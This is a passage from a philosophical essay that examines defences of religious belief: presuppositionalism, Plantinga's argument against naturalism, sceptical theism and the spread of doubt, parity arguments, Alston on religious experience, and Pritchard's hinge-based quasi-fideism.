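Cornelius Van Til, a Dutch-born theologian who taught at Westminster Theological Seminary in Philadelphia, thought that Christians should not start from their own minds and argue their way to God. On his view, known as presuppositionalism, everyone reasons from basic assumptions, and only the Christian ones make reasoning possible. His pupil Greg Bahnsen made the case in a well-known public debate with the atheist Gordon Stein in 1985. In outline, it runs:

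1. People reason, do science and tell right from wrong.
2. They could do none of this if the Christian God did not exist.
3. So the Christian God exists.

Philosophers call this a transcendental argument, meaning one that starts from something everybody accepts and asks what must be true for it to be possible. Bahnsen argued that the laws of logic are universal, unchanging and not made of matter, so an atheist who believes only in matter cannot account for them. He also argued that such an atheist cannot explain why nature should carry on tomorrow as it has until now. For the Christian, logic reflects how God thinks, and God keeps nature orderly. Van Til compared the unbeliever to a small girl he had seen on a train, who could reach her father's face to slap it only because he was holding her on his lap.

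Presuppositionalists admit that their reasoning is circular in a way, but they think all reasoning about an ultimate standard is. This resembles the "so do you" reply that worried Bartley, but Van Til thought that every starting point except the Christian one made knowledge impossible, so he rejected the conclusion that all starting points are equally good. He also granted that unbelievers know a great deal, because God exists whether they admit it or not. On this view, Thomas can know who wrote the letter, so Van Til's argument doesn't help Ruth with that question.

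The claim that reasoning requires the Christian God is very hard to establish. Some atheists believe in numbers and other immaterial things. Others say that the laws of logic need no explanation, since they could not have been different. Barry Stroud objected that transcendental arguments in general may show only what we have to *believe* in order to reason, and such a belief could still be false.

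A Muslim could say the same, since Islam also teaches that one eternal, all-knowing God sustains the world. Al-Ghazālī credited God with restoring his trust in reason. He also held that God, rather than the fire, makes cotton burn when fire touches it, and that nature is regular because God usually acts in the same way. This explains the order of nature at least as directly as Bahnsen's account does.

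Van Til answered by appealing to the Trinity. The world contains both unity and variety (there are many dogs, but they are all dogs), and he thought only a God who is both one and three could explain how these fit together. It is unclear why variety has to exist in God before it can exist in the world. A Muslim could also argue, as Bayle's abbot does, that the Trinity is itself hard to reconcile with logic.

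Bahnsen criticised Islam on its own terms, arguing that the Qur'an endorses the earlier scriptures but contradicts them. Muslims commonly answer that people corrupted those scriptures. Settling this dispute requires examining old manuscripts, which Christians, Muslims and atheists can all do by the same methods. If presuppositionalists need such evidence to eliminate a rival, they have not shown that Christianity is the only possible basis for weighing evidence. They would also have to eliminate every other rival, including those nobody has thought of yet.

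### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher who also holds that belief in God needs no argument, has tried to show that naturalism undermines itself. By naturalism he means the view that there is no God or anything like God. He doesn't object to evolution, which God could have guided, but he thinks nobody can reasonably believe in both evolution and naturalism.

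Let N be naturalism, E the claim that our minds evolved, and R the claim that our faculties, such as memory and perception, are reliable, meaning that they mostly give us true beliefs. A defeater is a reason to give up a belief that one already holds. Plantinga argues:

1. P(R | N and E) is low.
2. Anyone who believes N and E, and sees that this probability is low, has a defeater for R.
3. Anyone with a defeater for R has a defeater for everything her faculties tell her, including N and E.
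4. So nobody who sees this can rationally believe N and E.

Plantinga thinks the probability is low because natural selection acts on behaviour, not on whether beliefs are true. He imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who would like to pet a tiger but believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Paul survives, although his belief is false. Plantinga adds that, if naturalism is true, a belief presumably moves our muscles through its physical make-up, and its content (what is believed) makes no difference. Selection could not then remove false beliefs, and any given belief would be about as likely to be false as true. If someone has 1,000 independent beliefs, each with a probability of one half of being true, the chance that at least three quarters are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

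Critics reply that Paul needs more than one lucky mistake. He also has to find water, avoid snakes and get home, and few false beliefs would work in all those situations. Plantinga answers that errors can be systematic. A tribe who thought that everything was a witch might believe "that witch is dangerous" of every tiger and "this witch is good to eat" of every apple. But the tribe would still be right about what is dangerous and what is edible, and those beliefs seem to be the ones that keep them alive.

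Many naturalists also deny that the content of a belief has no effect on behaviour. They think a brain state is about tigers because tigers regularly cause it and it guides what a person does about tigers. If so, beliefs about tigers are much more likely to be true than false, and we shouldn't expect them to be independent of one another, so Plantinga's tiny probability doesn't apply.

Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober objected that a low probability does not by itself create a defeater. The probability that a randomly chosen person speaks Finnish is low, but this gives a woman who is speaking it no reason to doubt that she can. Likewise, a naturalist may have plenty of other evidence that her memory works. Plantinga responds that she would be collecting that evidence with the faculties that are in doubt, which is like asking a suspected liar whether he lies. The theist also uses her own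 faculties when she concludes that God made them reliable, but Plantinga says that she never had a defeater to overcome.

Plantinga's argument is perhaps strongest when applied to subjects remote from survival. Natural selection may have made us good at judging threats such as tigers without making us good at judging whether naturalism is true. That would be a real problem for confident naturalists, but also for theists who rely on arguments about similarly remote subjects. Rejecting naturalism also doesn't require accepting God. Thomas Nagel, an atheist with similar worries about reason, suggested in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that nature itself may tend towards producing minds.

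### An experience of God that vouches for the senses

In *Going Nuclear*, Law considers a theist who relies on experience instead of proof. She says nobody can show that our sense experiences come from a real world and not from a supercomputer, so an atheist who trusts his senses makes a leap of faith. She also has experiences in which God seems to reveal himself. If she trusts those, she doesn't need a second leap to trust her senses, because a good God would not let them systematically deceive her. She and the atheist have each made one leap, so she concludes that their positions are level.

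Law allows that every belief about the world outside our minds may be a matter of faith, but it does not follow that the theist's and the atheist's leaps of faith are equally reasonable. He thinks we have good grounds to distrust religious experiences. Even without those grounds, he argues, the theist's assumption undermines itself in a way the atheist's does not. Once the theist trusts her senses, she finds far more suffering than an all-powerful and supremely good God would allow.

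That is a clever answer, but it depends on the argument from evil. We can see that a fawn is burning, but we have to infer that God has no good reason to permit it. If the theist can block that inference, God can still vouch for her senses. However, the most popular way of blocking it may undermine God's guarantee that her senses are reliable.

### The argument from evil and the four sceptical theses

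William Rowe published the example of the fawn in 1979. Philosophers now usually state the argument in terms of inscrutable and gratuitous evils. An evil is *inscrutable* if, after careful thought, we can't think of anything that would justify God in permitting it, and *gratuitous* if nothing would justify him in permitting it. Machuca quotes Bergmann's definition of a justification as a good that outweighs the evil and that God could not obtain without permitting that evil or another at least as bad. If God existed, he would permit no gratuitous evil, so the argument depends on inferring from inscrutable evils that some are probably gratuitous.

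Sceptical theists reject this inference. Its nickname is the "noseeum" inference, because it has the form "we don't see 'em, so they probably aren't there". Such inferences are sometimes good. If I look into my garage from the street and see no elephants, there are probably no elephants in it. But I can't conclude that it contains no insects. Bergmann thinks that God's reasons are more like the insects, and he supports this with four theses. We have no good reason, he says, to think that:

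- the goods we know of are a representative sample of all possible goods
- the evils we know of are a representative sample of all possible evils
- the connections we know of, where obtaining some good requires permitting some evil, are representative of all such connections
- the moral value we see in a complicated situation is the value it really has.

None of these theses mentions God's existence, and Bergmann thinks that atheists should accept them too.

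*The Skepticism of Skeptical Theism* (Wierenga 2019) discusses a further reply from Rowe, that even if the fawn's suffering serves some purpose, it is unlikely that all the intense suffering in the world does. Suppose there were 1,000 independent cases, each with a 99% chance of being justified. The chance that all of them were justified would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Wierenga answers that the sceptical theist treats the probability in each case as unknown, so there is nothing to multiply. This blocks Rowe's reply, but it requires the sceptical theist to say that we have no idea how likely it is that God has a reason, which goes beyond modest uncertainty.

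### How the doubt may spread

This ignorance could cause trouble for morality. Bruce Russell imagines an onlooker who could easily have stopped the murder of a child but did nothing. If an unknown good might justify God in not intervening, the same good might justify the onlooker. Wierenga replies that people should act on the consequences they can reasonably foresee, and that God may have let the suffering begin so that somebody else could prevent it. This is a fair answer about how we should act, though Machuca objects that we would still not know whether our actions were for the best.

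Ignorance of God's reasons may also threaten beliefs that have nothing to do with morality:

1. If God exists, he has the power to give us false beliefs about almost anything.
2. A good God may do so if he has a good enough reason.
3. We have no idea how likely it is that he has such a reason.
4. So we have no idea how likely it is that he is deceiving us.

An all-powerful God could deceive us. Hobbes's examples of doctors and parents support the claim that a good God may do so, and Law adds a verse in which St Paul describes God sending some people "a powerful delusion". The sceptical theist used the claim about our ignorance to defend God against the argument from evil. If she didn't know enough to say that God probably has no reason to let the fawn burn, she doesn't seem to know enough to say that he probably has no reason to deceive her.

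We can apply these steps to the past. Russell supposes that God created the world 100 years ago, with records and rocks that make it look much older. Gosse could say that God would not lie to us in the Bible, but a sceptical theist is not obviously entitled to say even that. Ian Wilks imagines an eccentric theist who believes that the Earth is young, has pink elephants and is orbited by the sun. When scientists show him evidence against this, he replies that God may have good reasons for giving us misleading evidence.

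The same steps apply to the external world and to revelation. Wielenberg (2010) considers claims that people believe only because God has told them, such as that everyone who believes in the Son will have eternal life. If believers can't tell how likely it is that God has a reason to say this even though it is false, they don't know that it is true. Wielenberg claimed only that this argument was at least as plausible as the sceptical theist's reply to the argument from evil, not that it was sound. Sceptical theists must therefore accept both or give up both. *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) denies that the two are equally plausible.

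If the doubt spreads this far, it removes the guarantees described earlier. Descartes and Law's theist both inferred from God's goodness that he would not let their senses deceive them, and a sceptical theist can't make that inference. This is also a problem for Plantinga, whom both Law and Machuca count as a sceptical theist. He says our faculties are unlikely to be reliable if naturalism is true. But if we know so little about God's reasons, it is hard to see how we can tell that our faculties are likely to be reliable if God made them.

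### Whether we know independently that God is not deceiving us

Bergmann replies that we don't have to work out God's reasons to know that God isn't deceiving us. Law quotes Bergmann's example of Sally, an agnostic who accepts all four theses and knows, as everyone else does, that she has two hands. From this she can conclude that she is not a deceived brain in a vat, and that if God exists, he had no overriding reason to make her believe falsely that she has hands. John Beaudoin similarly argues that if I have checked what a man called Smith told me with my own eyes, I don't need to know whether Smith is honest.

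Law objects that checking works in Smith's case only because Smith has no control over my eyes. He offers a different comparison, in which I see what looks like an orange on the table. Then a reliable person tells me about Olly, who owns a projector that can produce a perfect image of an orange. Before I came in, Olly drew a ball from an urn. If it was black, he projected the image. Otherwise, he put a real orange on the table. I don't know how many of the balls are black.

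It would be absurd to reason that because I can see an orange, there is one, and that Olly therefore didn't draw a black ball. The story about Olly gives me a reason to distrust the source of my belief in the orange, without showing that the belief is false. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. Law thinks that sceptical theists have accepted a similar story about God. He adds that an atheist can accept all four theses without harm, because he is like somebody who believes in the urn but not in Olly. If Law is right, the symmetry does break, but to the theist's disadvantage.

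Machuca replies in a 2024 article that every independent source of knowledge is open to the same doubt. If the theist appeals to the evidence for common-sense beliefs, he answers that God might have a reason for making weak evidence look strong. If she appeals to philosophers' arguments against scepticism or to intuition, God might have a reason for making bad arguments look sound or unreliable intuition seem reliable. If she objects that all this is far-fetched, Machuca answers that it is no more far-fetched than God having a reason to allow the torture and murder of a young child.

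Bergmann and Machuca both find the four theses plausible. Bergmann is sure global scepticism is false, so he doubts the theses lead to it. Machuca is comfortable with radical scepticism and recommends that the theist question her theism. Someone who rejects both global scepticism and Machuca's advice can still ask whether the comparison with Olly is fair. A theist might say that God, unlike Olly, is very unlikely to deceive us. But then she is claiming to know something about God's reasons after all, and Rowe can ask why we can't make a similar judgement about the fawn. I don't see how Bergmann can answer this without weakening his reply to Rowe.

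### Attempts to limit the doubt

Wierenga thinks critics overlook that the sceptical theist never doubted the fawn suffered, only whether some good justified it. In the same way, she can be sure that the world is more than 100 years old and wonder only about God's reasons. If a sceptic asks how she knows its age, she is "in the same boat as everyone else". That would be right if she faced only the bare possibility the sceptic raises. But she also believes in a being who could have faked the world's age, and she says she can't estimate the chance that he had reason to.

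Jonbäck (2018), in *Why Skeptical Theists are Not Involved in a Scenario of Olly-Style Deception*, suggests adding an exception to the theses. With this exception, we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of are representative, except for those that might give God a reason to deceive us about reality. He compares this to looking for a lost key. The key may be in my room, but I have checked the desk, so I needn't doubt whether it is there. He defends the exception by appealing to common sense and to the Judeo-Christian teaching that God made people in his image and wants them to explore his creation.

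The comparison with the key works only if somebody has looked on the desk. The teaching about God's wishes comes from revelation, which is itself in doubt. Common sense is a better basis, but an atheist can use it too. She can accept the four theses with an exception for goods that might justify letting a fawn burn for days, and call that common sense too. Jonbäck would need to explain why his exception is reasonable and hers is not.

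In *Skeptical Theism Unscathed*, Hendricks argues that the objections fail if certain popular theories of knowledge and justification are true. On an externalist theory, a theist knows there is an orange in front of her if her eyes are working properly in suitable conditions, even if she can't say how likely God is to deceive her. Law replies that she might know this and still be unreasonable to keep believing it. He compares her to someone who sees a red object and keeps believing it is red despite strong but misleading evidence that a red lamp is making white objects look red.

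Hendricks also uses William Alston's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a socially established practice that is not massively incoherent. Christians have formed beliefs from the Bible for centuries, so he thinks those beliefs qualify. Ruth's belief may also qualify if her church has trusted its founder for long enough, but so may the beliefs of rival churches. Hendricks accepts that, on this theory, a practice that began with bad testimony could justify the beliefs of later generations. He adds that this would be troubling if those generations learned of the bad origin, and the secretary's letter suggests that Ruth has.

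In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg (2025) now agrees that the modest theses do not by themselves undermine trust in God's word. He instead attributes the problem to the amount of inscrutable evil. If God exists, he argues, the best explanation of so much inscrutable evil is that people generally have little understanding of God's reasons for acting, a view Wielenberg calls opaque theism. He combines this with what he takes to be a record of divine deception about the future. In Matthew's Gospel, for example, Jesus tells his disciples that "this generation" will not pass away before the events of the end have taken place.

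Wielenberg compares God to a waiter. Customers may normally presume that a waiter won't poison their coffee, but not if he has poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons they can't understand. Wielenberg concludes that God's statements about the future don't give us knowledge. His objection is narrower than Law's, since it doesn't challenge beliefs about oranges or the past, and it depends heavily on how the Gospels are interpreted. Many Christians think that the events Jesus predicted have already happened, or that he didn't mean they would happen within his listeners' lifetimes. A theist who doesn't accept the New Testament can ignore most of Wielenberg's examples.

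Simek's *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* (2025) raises another objection, which doesn't involve deception. It builds on an argument by Climenhaga about the probability of all the evil we observe, given that God exists. Some sceptical theists say we can know only that this probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. But we need the number to calculate, by Bayes's rule, how probable God's existence is in light of that evil. Suppose, with invented figures, that God's existence has a prior probability of 0.5, and that the evil we observe has a probability of 0.2 if there is no God. If the probability of that evil given God is 0, the probability that God exists falls to 0. If it is 1, the probability that God exists rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. A theist who can't say where between 0 and 1 the number lies therefore can't say whether God probably exists.

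The sceptical theist could say that we can estimate the probability of the world's evil as a whole, and claim ignorance only about particular cases such as the fawn. Simek argues that this won't work because the whole is made up of the particular cases, so ignorance about each means ignorance about the total. If he and Climenhaga are right, she can use her doubt to block probabilistic arguments from evil only by becoming an agnostic. Even if she never based her belief in God on a calculation, she would still have to explain why she is confident that God exists when, by her own account, she can't tell whether the evidence makes it likely.

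## Telling a fair demand for equal standards from a retreat into doubt

Sceptical theists get into difficulty because their doubt spreads to beliefs they want to keep. A believer can avoid this by starting from a belief she shares with her critic and asking him to judge her religion by the same standard. Ruth did this when she told Thomas that he takes his historians on trust just as she takes her founder. She also said that nobody can really know anything, but the two remarks conflict. If nobody has any good reason to believe anything, Thomas has no good reason to trust his historians. But if he does have one, trusting people can be reasonable, and Ruth can fairly ask why it isn't in her case.

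Philosophers call this a parity argument. Its general form is:

1. An ordinary belief, such as the belief that other people have minds, is reasonable.
2. It is reasonable because it meets a certain standard, even if it fails a stricter one.
3. The disputed belief meets the same standard.
4. So the disputed belief is reasonable too.

A general sceptic rejects the first premise. This matters in practice because a critic can answer a parity argument by showing that the disputed belief falls short of the standard, but showing this doesn't help if every belief falls short.

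Some believers have combined the demand for equal standards with scepticism. Meynell's *Introduction* to a book of essays on Penelhum's work describes Penelhum as especially critical of parity arguments. In the same book, Penelhum says that Pascal and Kierkegaard used an openly sceptical version, which assumes that people hold their common-sense beliefs without rational justification. That version can show that faith is no less justified than common sense, but not that either is reasonable. Most recent defenders of religious belief make the same comparison without the scepticism.

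### God and other minds

I can't feel another person's toothache. When I see a man groan and hold his jaw, I may reason by analogy that I do this when my tooth hurts, so his tooth probably hurts too. But I am then generalising from one case, my own, to billions of people.

Plantinga (1967) compared what he considered the best arguments for other minds and for God. The argument for God is that the universe resembles things people have designed, so it probably had a designer. He decided that both arguments fail in the same way. But it is obviously rational to believe that other people have minds, so he concluded that it is rational to believe in God as well.

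Ostien points out in *God, Other Minds, and the Inference to the Best Explanation* that this depends on neither belief having a better argument. A critic might say that other minds best explain what people do, such as describing pains and dreams that I have never had. If that is a good argument, belief in other minds meets a higher standard than Plantinga supposed, and the theist has to show that belief in God meets it too. Even if the best arguments for both beliefs fail, the beliefs may differ in other ways, just as two applicants who fail the same written test are not equally qualified if one has done the job for ten years.

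### Belief in God without an argument

Plantinga later argued more directly, in *Is Belief in God Properly Basic?*, that a person can reasonably believe in God without inferring God's existence from anything else. Philosophers call a belief *basic* if the person doesn't hold it on the strength of other beliefs. I believe that 72 × 71 = 5112 because I worked it out from simpler sums, but my belief that 2 + 1 = 3 is basic. A basic belief is *properly* basic if it is reasonable to hold it in this way.

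Many foundationalists have held that only two kinds of belief are properly basic: self-evident ones, and ones the believer can't be wrong about, such as that she seems to see something red. By that rule, belief in God needs evidence. Plantinga objects that the rule excludes beliefs that are clearly reasonable without an argument, such as "I had breakfast this morning" and "that person is angry". He also objects that the rule doesn't meet its own standard, because it isn't self-evident, people can be wrong about it, and nobody has derived it from beliefs that qualify.

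Plantinga adds that basic beliefs are not groundless. When I see a tree, I don't infer that it is there, but my experience justifies me in believing it. That justification depends on the circumstances, so I am not justified in believing that a wall is pink if I know I am wearing rose-coloured glasses. In the same way, he says, someone may look at the night sky and find herself believing that God made it, or confess a wrong and believe that God forgives her. Strictly speaking, these particular beliefs are the basic ones, and God's existence follows from them. Likewise, "I had breakfast more than an hour ago" may be basic, and it follows that the world is more than five minutes old.

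Holyer doubts that Plantinga's argument is still a parity argument, since it gives belief in God grounds of its own. But Plantinga still needs the comparison with remembering breakfast to show that a belief can be reasonable without an argument. He acknowledges that the comparison doesn't prove that belief in God is properly basic, because properly basic beliefs might include memories but not belief in God.

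Suppose Ruth says her belief in the creed is basic, because whenever she reads the prophecy she finds herself certain that the founder wrote it before the war. By Plantinga's own account, she can lose her justification if she learns something that counts against the belief, just as I lose mine when I learn about the glasses, so she would still have to answer the secretary's letter.

### The Great Pumpkin

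In the comic strip *Peanuts*, a boy called Linus waits every Halloween for the Great Pumpkin. Plantinga considers the objection that if belief in God can be properly basic, so can belief in the Great Pumpkin, belief in astrology, or the belief that a man can fly round the room by flapping his arms.

Plantinga first replies that people can reject a bad rule without accepting everything it excluded. Some philosophers once held that a statement has meaning only if experience can verify it. Someone who rejects their rule can still call "'Twas brillig, and the slithy toves" nonsense. This reply is correct, and it answers the charge that Plantinga must accept every belief as basic just because he has no rule of his own.

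Plantinga then proposes finding a better rule by collecting clear examples of beliefs that are properly basic and of beliefs that aren't, and looking for a rule that fits them. Christians will count belief in God as properly basic. Followers of Bertrand Russell may disagree, but Plantinga doesn't think this matters: "The Christian community is responsible to its set of examples, not to theirs."

But a community of believers in the Great Pumpkin could collect its own examples in the same way. The philosopher Michael Martin objected that followers of voodoo could defend their beliefs by Plantinga's method. Plantinga does offer a relevant difference between God and the Great Pumpkin. He says that God may have given us a natural tendency to see his hand in the world, whereas there is no Great Pumpkin and nobody has a natural tendency to believe in one.

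Plantinga can't persuade a Pumpkin believer with the premise that there is no Great Pumpkin, because the believer would reject it. The point about natural tendencies is much better, because anyone can look for evidence of it. People in many cultures have believed in gods, but hardly anyone would have thought of the Great Pumpkin without the comic strip. This may be enough to exclude Linus's belief, but it doesn't exclude Islam or Hinduism. It also doesn't support Ruth's claim about the date of a prophecy, since nobody has a natural tendency to believe that.

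### Alston's double standard

Alston (1986), in *Perceiving God*, compares religious experience with sense perception. If a dog seems to me to be wagging its tail, I am justified in believing that it is, unless I have good enough reason to think I am wrong or my experience is misleading. Alston thinks someone who seems to experience God comforting her has the same provisional justification for believing that God is comforting her.

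When a critic asks for independent evidence that experiences of God are reliable, Alston replies that nobody has such evidence for the senses either. We used our senses to find out that our eyes usually work. If we allow circular evidence, believers can offer it too, since they say they have learned from experiences of God that he lets people experience him. If we don't, the senses also fail the critic's test. A critic who allows circular evidence only for the senses applies a double standard.

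Alston discusses some real differences between sense perception and religious experience. Everybody uses the senses all day, while only some people seem to experience God, and then rarely and indistinctly. He asks why an ability that few people have should be less reliable than one that everybody has. Christians can explain its rarity by saying that God reveals himself to people who meet certain moral conditions.

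Sense perception is also easier to check. If I report a morel at a certain spot, and several competent people look there straight away and find nothing, I was wrong. Nobody can test a report of God's presence this way. Alston says the test works for mushrooms because physical things behave regularly, and that we shouldn't expect God to be so predictable. Christians have their own checks, such as whether the experience fits their doctrine and whether it improves the person's life. Alston calls it "epistemic chauvinism" to fault one way of forming beliefs for lacking the special features of another.

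In *Does Religious Experience Justify Religious Belief?*, a debate between Alston and Fales, Fales argues that people must cross-check religious experiences before using them to justify beliefs, and that in most cases they can't do so properly. Alston is right that a check that works for mushrooms may not work for God. But a method deserves more trust if it could expose its own mistakes. The believer is also using her religion to explain why she can't run the test, much as a medium can say that spirits stay away when sceptics are in the room.

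Adams (1994) raises another doubt about comparing religious experience with sense perception. He places sense perception in the substructure of our thought and religion in the superstructure, and notes that children form beliefs using their senses before they learn to speak. If he is right, a person who stopped trusting her senses would have almost nothing left to reason with, while a person who stopped trusting her religious experiences could still find her way home and read old letters. So we may have a reason to trust the senses that doesn't extend to religious experience.

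### When rival religions meet the same standard

Alston regarded conflict between religions as "by far the most serious difficulty" for his view. Christians, Muslims and Hindus all report experiences that support their own traditions, and they can't all be right. In *Religious Diversity and Perceptual Knowledge of God*, Alston tries to show that a Christian may still reasonably continue to believe.

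He judges whole practices of forming beliefs instead of judging beliefs one at a time. Schellenberg (1994), in *Religious Experience and Religious Diversity*, lists the conditions that Alston thinks a practice has to meet:

- People teach it to one another and share it.
- It includes ways of checking particular beliefs.
- Its results support its claim to be reliable.
- There is no sufficient reason to think it unreliable.

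The condition about results is circular, since people use their senses to check whether their predictions have come true. But a practice can still fail it. Alston says that reading tea leaves shows no comparable success, even by its own methods. Christians, however, often find that they grow spiritually as their religion promised. Other major religions seem to meet the condition as well as Christianity does.

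Alston considers the objection that if several people see a car accident and give conflicting accounts, each should become less confident unless she has reason to think she had the best view. He replies that the witnesses know how to settle their dispute, for example by asking who was paying attention or finding more witnesses. People of different religions have no agreed procedure for settling theirs, so he thinks it counts much less against a Christian that she can't show she is in a better position.

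To support this, Alston imagines cultures that see the world differently. We see separate objects, another people sees one continuous stuff that is denser in some places than in others, and a third sees a series of brief events. Each way works equally well in daily life and in science, and no neutral argument favours any of them. He says that we should "sit tight" and continue to see things as we do, and that Christians may do the same. He gives members of other religions the same right. He also concedes that religious diversity should reduce a Christian's confidence, but not enough to make her belief irrational.

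In the imagined case, all three cultures can walk through a forest without bumping into trees. This success gives them reason to trust whatever their descriptions have in common, but it doesn't show which description is correct.

The lack of an agreed procedure doesn't obviously help either. If a Christian has no reason to think her religion is better placed than nine conflicting ones, she is still more likely to be wrong than right, as with the ten creeds earlier. Alston says that a belief is justified only if the person formed it in a way that makes it likely to be true. So if the major religions are equally well placed and conflict as much as he supposes, his own standard seems to count against all of them.

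Schellenberg notes that Alston was arguing from the worst case, in which no neutral evidence favours Christianity, and that Alston suggested such evidence might exist. If it does, a Christian may be justified in preferring her religion, but because of the evidence rather than parity.

### Whether parity is enough

Replying to *Perceiving God* in the same journal issue, Penelhum agreed that many critics of religious experience apply a double standard, and admitted he had once done so himself. But he argued that if several incompatible religions all have a right to their beliefs, it is hard to refuse the same right to Marxists, Freudians and secular humanists, who also have their own insights and ways of explaining disagreement.

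Penelhum goes further in his later comments in the book Meynell introduces. Even if a parity argument succeeds, he says, it shows only that people who already hold a religious belief may keep it. We can barely imagine living without trusting our senses, but plenty of people live without religion, and the argument gives them no reason to adopt one. It may also make believers less sure. Someone who defends her faith by saying it is as well placed as its rivals has to keep in mind that those rivals are equally well placed. Penelhum thinks this is a particular worry for Christians, because the New Testament seems to require assurance.

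He also notices a tension in Alston's defence. Alston has to stress how similar religious experience is to sense perception to gain support from the comparison, but also how different they are to answer critics who want the same tests for both. Alston might manage both if the similarities concern what makes a belief reasonable and the differences don't, but he has to show this for each difference.

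In *Parity Is Not Enough*, an essay in a volume by Alston, Audi and colleagues (1992), Penelhum concludes that believers need natural theology, the attempt to support belief in God with arguments that don't rely on revelation. A successful argument would show that belief is more than permissible, because people who understood the evidence would be unreasonable not to believe. He doubted that anyone had found such an argument, and regretted it.

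Holyer agrees that religious belief needs evidence. On his Pascalian view, described earlier, parity is only the starting point. Once scepticism has led people to revise their standards, a believer still has to produce evidence, which may be good enough if proof is not required.

He also considers an objection to this sort of evidence, that we can't infer what a being would want to do from the idea that it is all-powerful and all-knowing. He suggests making the belief more specific. For example, a Christian can say that God wants people to know him, and then look for signs that he has tried to make himself known. This seems right, but evidence can then count against the belief too, as it could for Huemer's theist. The same is true of Ruth's creed, which is very specific.

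### Smith on God and the external world

Smith, in *God and the External World*, the same philosopher who separated the closure and underdetermination arguments, begins with an argument that an atheist might use:

1. Nobody would take religious experiences to come from God unless she already believed in God.
2. So these experiences are not genuine evidence for God.
3. So anyone who believes in God only because of them is unjustified.

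He then replaces God with the external world. Nobody would take sights and sounds to come from physical objects without already believing that physical objects exist. It would follow that this belief is unjustified too. Hardly anyone accepts that, so something must be wrong with the argument. John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century theologian, had similarly complained that many arguments against religion prove too much.

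Smith rejects the step from the first claim to the second because it assumes that careful people can always agree on what their evidence supports. If there is an external world, the sight of a table is excellent evidence that there is a table, even if someone who thinks everything exists in the mind can't appreciate this. Belief in the external world "looks after itself" because, if it is true, the believer has plenty of evidence for it. Belief in God can do the same if it includes an account of how God makes himself known, such as Calvin's view that God has given everyone an awareness of him.

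Smith concludes only that if there is a God of this kind, belief in him is justified. This won't persuade an atheist or reassure anyone who has already started to doubt, but it does mean that a critic can't say "I have no idea whether God exists, but belief in him is unjustified". Plantinga (2001), in *Rationality and public evidence*, similarly holds that any plausible objection to the rationality of Christian belief depends on that belief being false.

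A conclusion like Smith's is fairly easy to reach. Ruth's church could add to its creed that God gives sincere readers a true sense of when the founder wrote. If the enlarged creed is true, Ruth has evidence for it whenever she has that sense. A rival church could add that God gives *its* readers a true sense that he wrote later. Each addition also makes the creed less probable to begin with, as it did when the sceptic added details to the vat story.

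Smith's defence doesn't protect the creed from the letter either, because the letter is evidence that the creed is false. He contrasts belief in God with beliefs like "the Earth is flat" or "my wife has been unfaithful". With beliefs of the second kind, we can ask whether the believer has good evidence without first deciding whether he is right. A belief about when a man wrote a text looks much more like these.

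### Hinge commitments

In *On Certainty*, a set of notes he wrote shortly before he died in 1951, Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that some ordinary certainties need no evidence, such as that I have two hands, that I have parents, and what my name is. We can question one belief only by relying on others, just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. Philosophers now call these certainties hinge commitments.

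In *Quasi-Fideism and Sceptical Fideism*, Pritchard explains why these certainties are unusual. Adults teach a child to wash her hands, not that she has them, and she "swallows down" the certainty that they are there. If I looked for my hands and didn't see them, I would normally doubt my eyesight, not that I have hands. Even if I realise that I have no reasons for this certainty, I am still certain. Ordinary beliefs are different. A person who saw that she had no reason at all to think that her train leaves at 9.40 could go on hoping that it does, but Pritchard doesn't think she could believe it in the sense that matters for knowledge.

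Sceptics and many of their opponents try to assess all our beliefs at once. If Wittgenstein is right, nobody can do this, because every assessment takes some hinges for granted. According to Pritchard, we don't know that our hinges are true, and more research couldn't change that. He compares wanting such knowledge to wanting to draw a square circle.

Sextus objected to unproved assumptions on the ground that somebody else could just as well assume the opposite, and his objection seems to apply to hinges too. A defender of hinges can answer that nobody in normal circumstances can really assume that he has no hands, because even someone who says he has none will go on using them.

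### Pritchard's quasi-fideism

Pritchard applies this idea to religion. A believer's most fundamental conviction, such as her belief that God exists, may be a hinge for her, because she is completely certain of it and uses it to judge other religious claims. Pritchard considers Montaigne a forerunner, who used scepticism to show that some religious convictions don't rest on reasons.

Pritchard calls his view *quasi*-fideism because it differs from ordinary fideism in two ways. First, only the most fundamental religious certainties are hinges. Other religious beliefs need reasons just as non-religious beliefs do, which explains how believers can argue about doctrine and persuade one another. Second, religion gets no special treatment, since everybody's beliefs depend on hinges. His parity argument is that critics can't condemn religious belief merely because it ultimately rests on something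 without rational support, since their own beliefs do too. This also answers the earlier complaint that fideists ask for special treatment.

If Pritchard is right, Ruth may not need a reason to believe in God, but she still needs one to believe the founder wrote before the war. That is a particular historical claim, and she treated it as open to evidence when she tried to explain the place name.

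#### Whether religious certainties work like certainties about hands

Almost everyone is certain whether they have hands, but many people are not certain that there is a God, and they can still count, weigh evidence and do history. The reply to Sextus is therefore weaker when it defends belief in God, because some people really do assume that there is no God.

But hinges needn't be universal. My name is a hinge for me but not for you. Hinges can also change. Wittgenstein treated it as certain that nobody had ever been to the moon, but this stopped being true in 1969. Pritchard accepts that a former hinge can become an ordinary belief that a person has reason to doubt. Elsewhere he describes particular hinges as expressions of one general certainty, that we are not radically mistaken, and people with different lives may express it differently.

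The example of names shows that a hinge can be personal, but not how conflicting hinges could be equally well placed. If I am certain that my name is Anna and you are certain that yours is Peter, we can both be right. But if one person is certain that God became man and another is certain that he never would, one of them is wrong. A person can be certain of a hinge that turns out to be false.

Many sincere believers have doubts, and some lose their faith after reading history or seeing someone suffer. Pritchard could say that their religious conviction was never a hinge, or that it stopped being one. But then quasi-fideism protects the faith of people least inclined to question it, and does little for thoughtful believers who sometimes question it.

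#### Whether any sect could claim the same status

Imagine a sect whose members have all learned from birth that the planets direct human lives. They have never doubted it, and they interpret everything else in its light. If a prediction fails, they blame the astrologer's arithmetic. Their belief seems to have all the marks of a hinge. A proper hinge may also have to make some kind of inquiry possible, but the influence of the planets does this for astrology just as God's existence does it for inquiry into God's nature.

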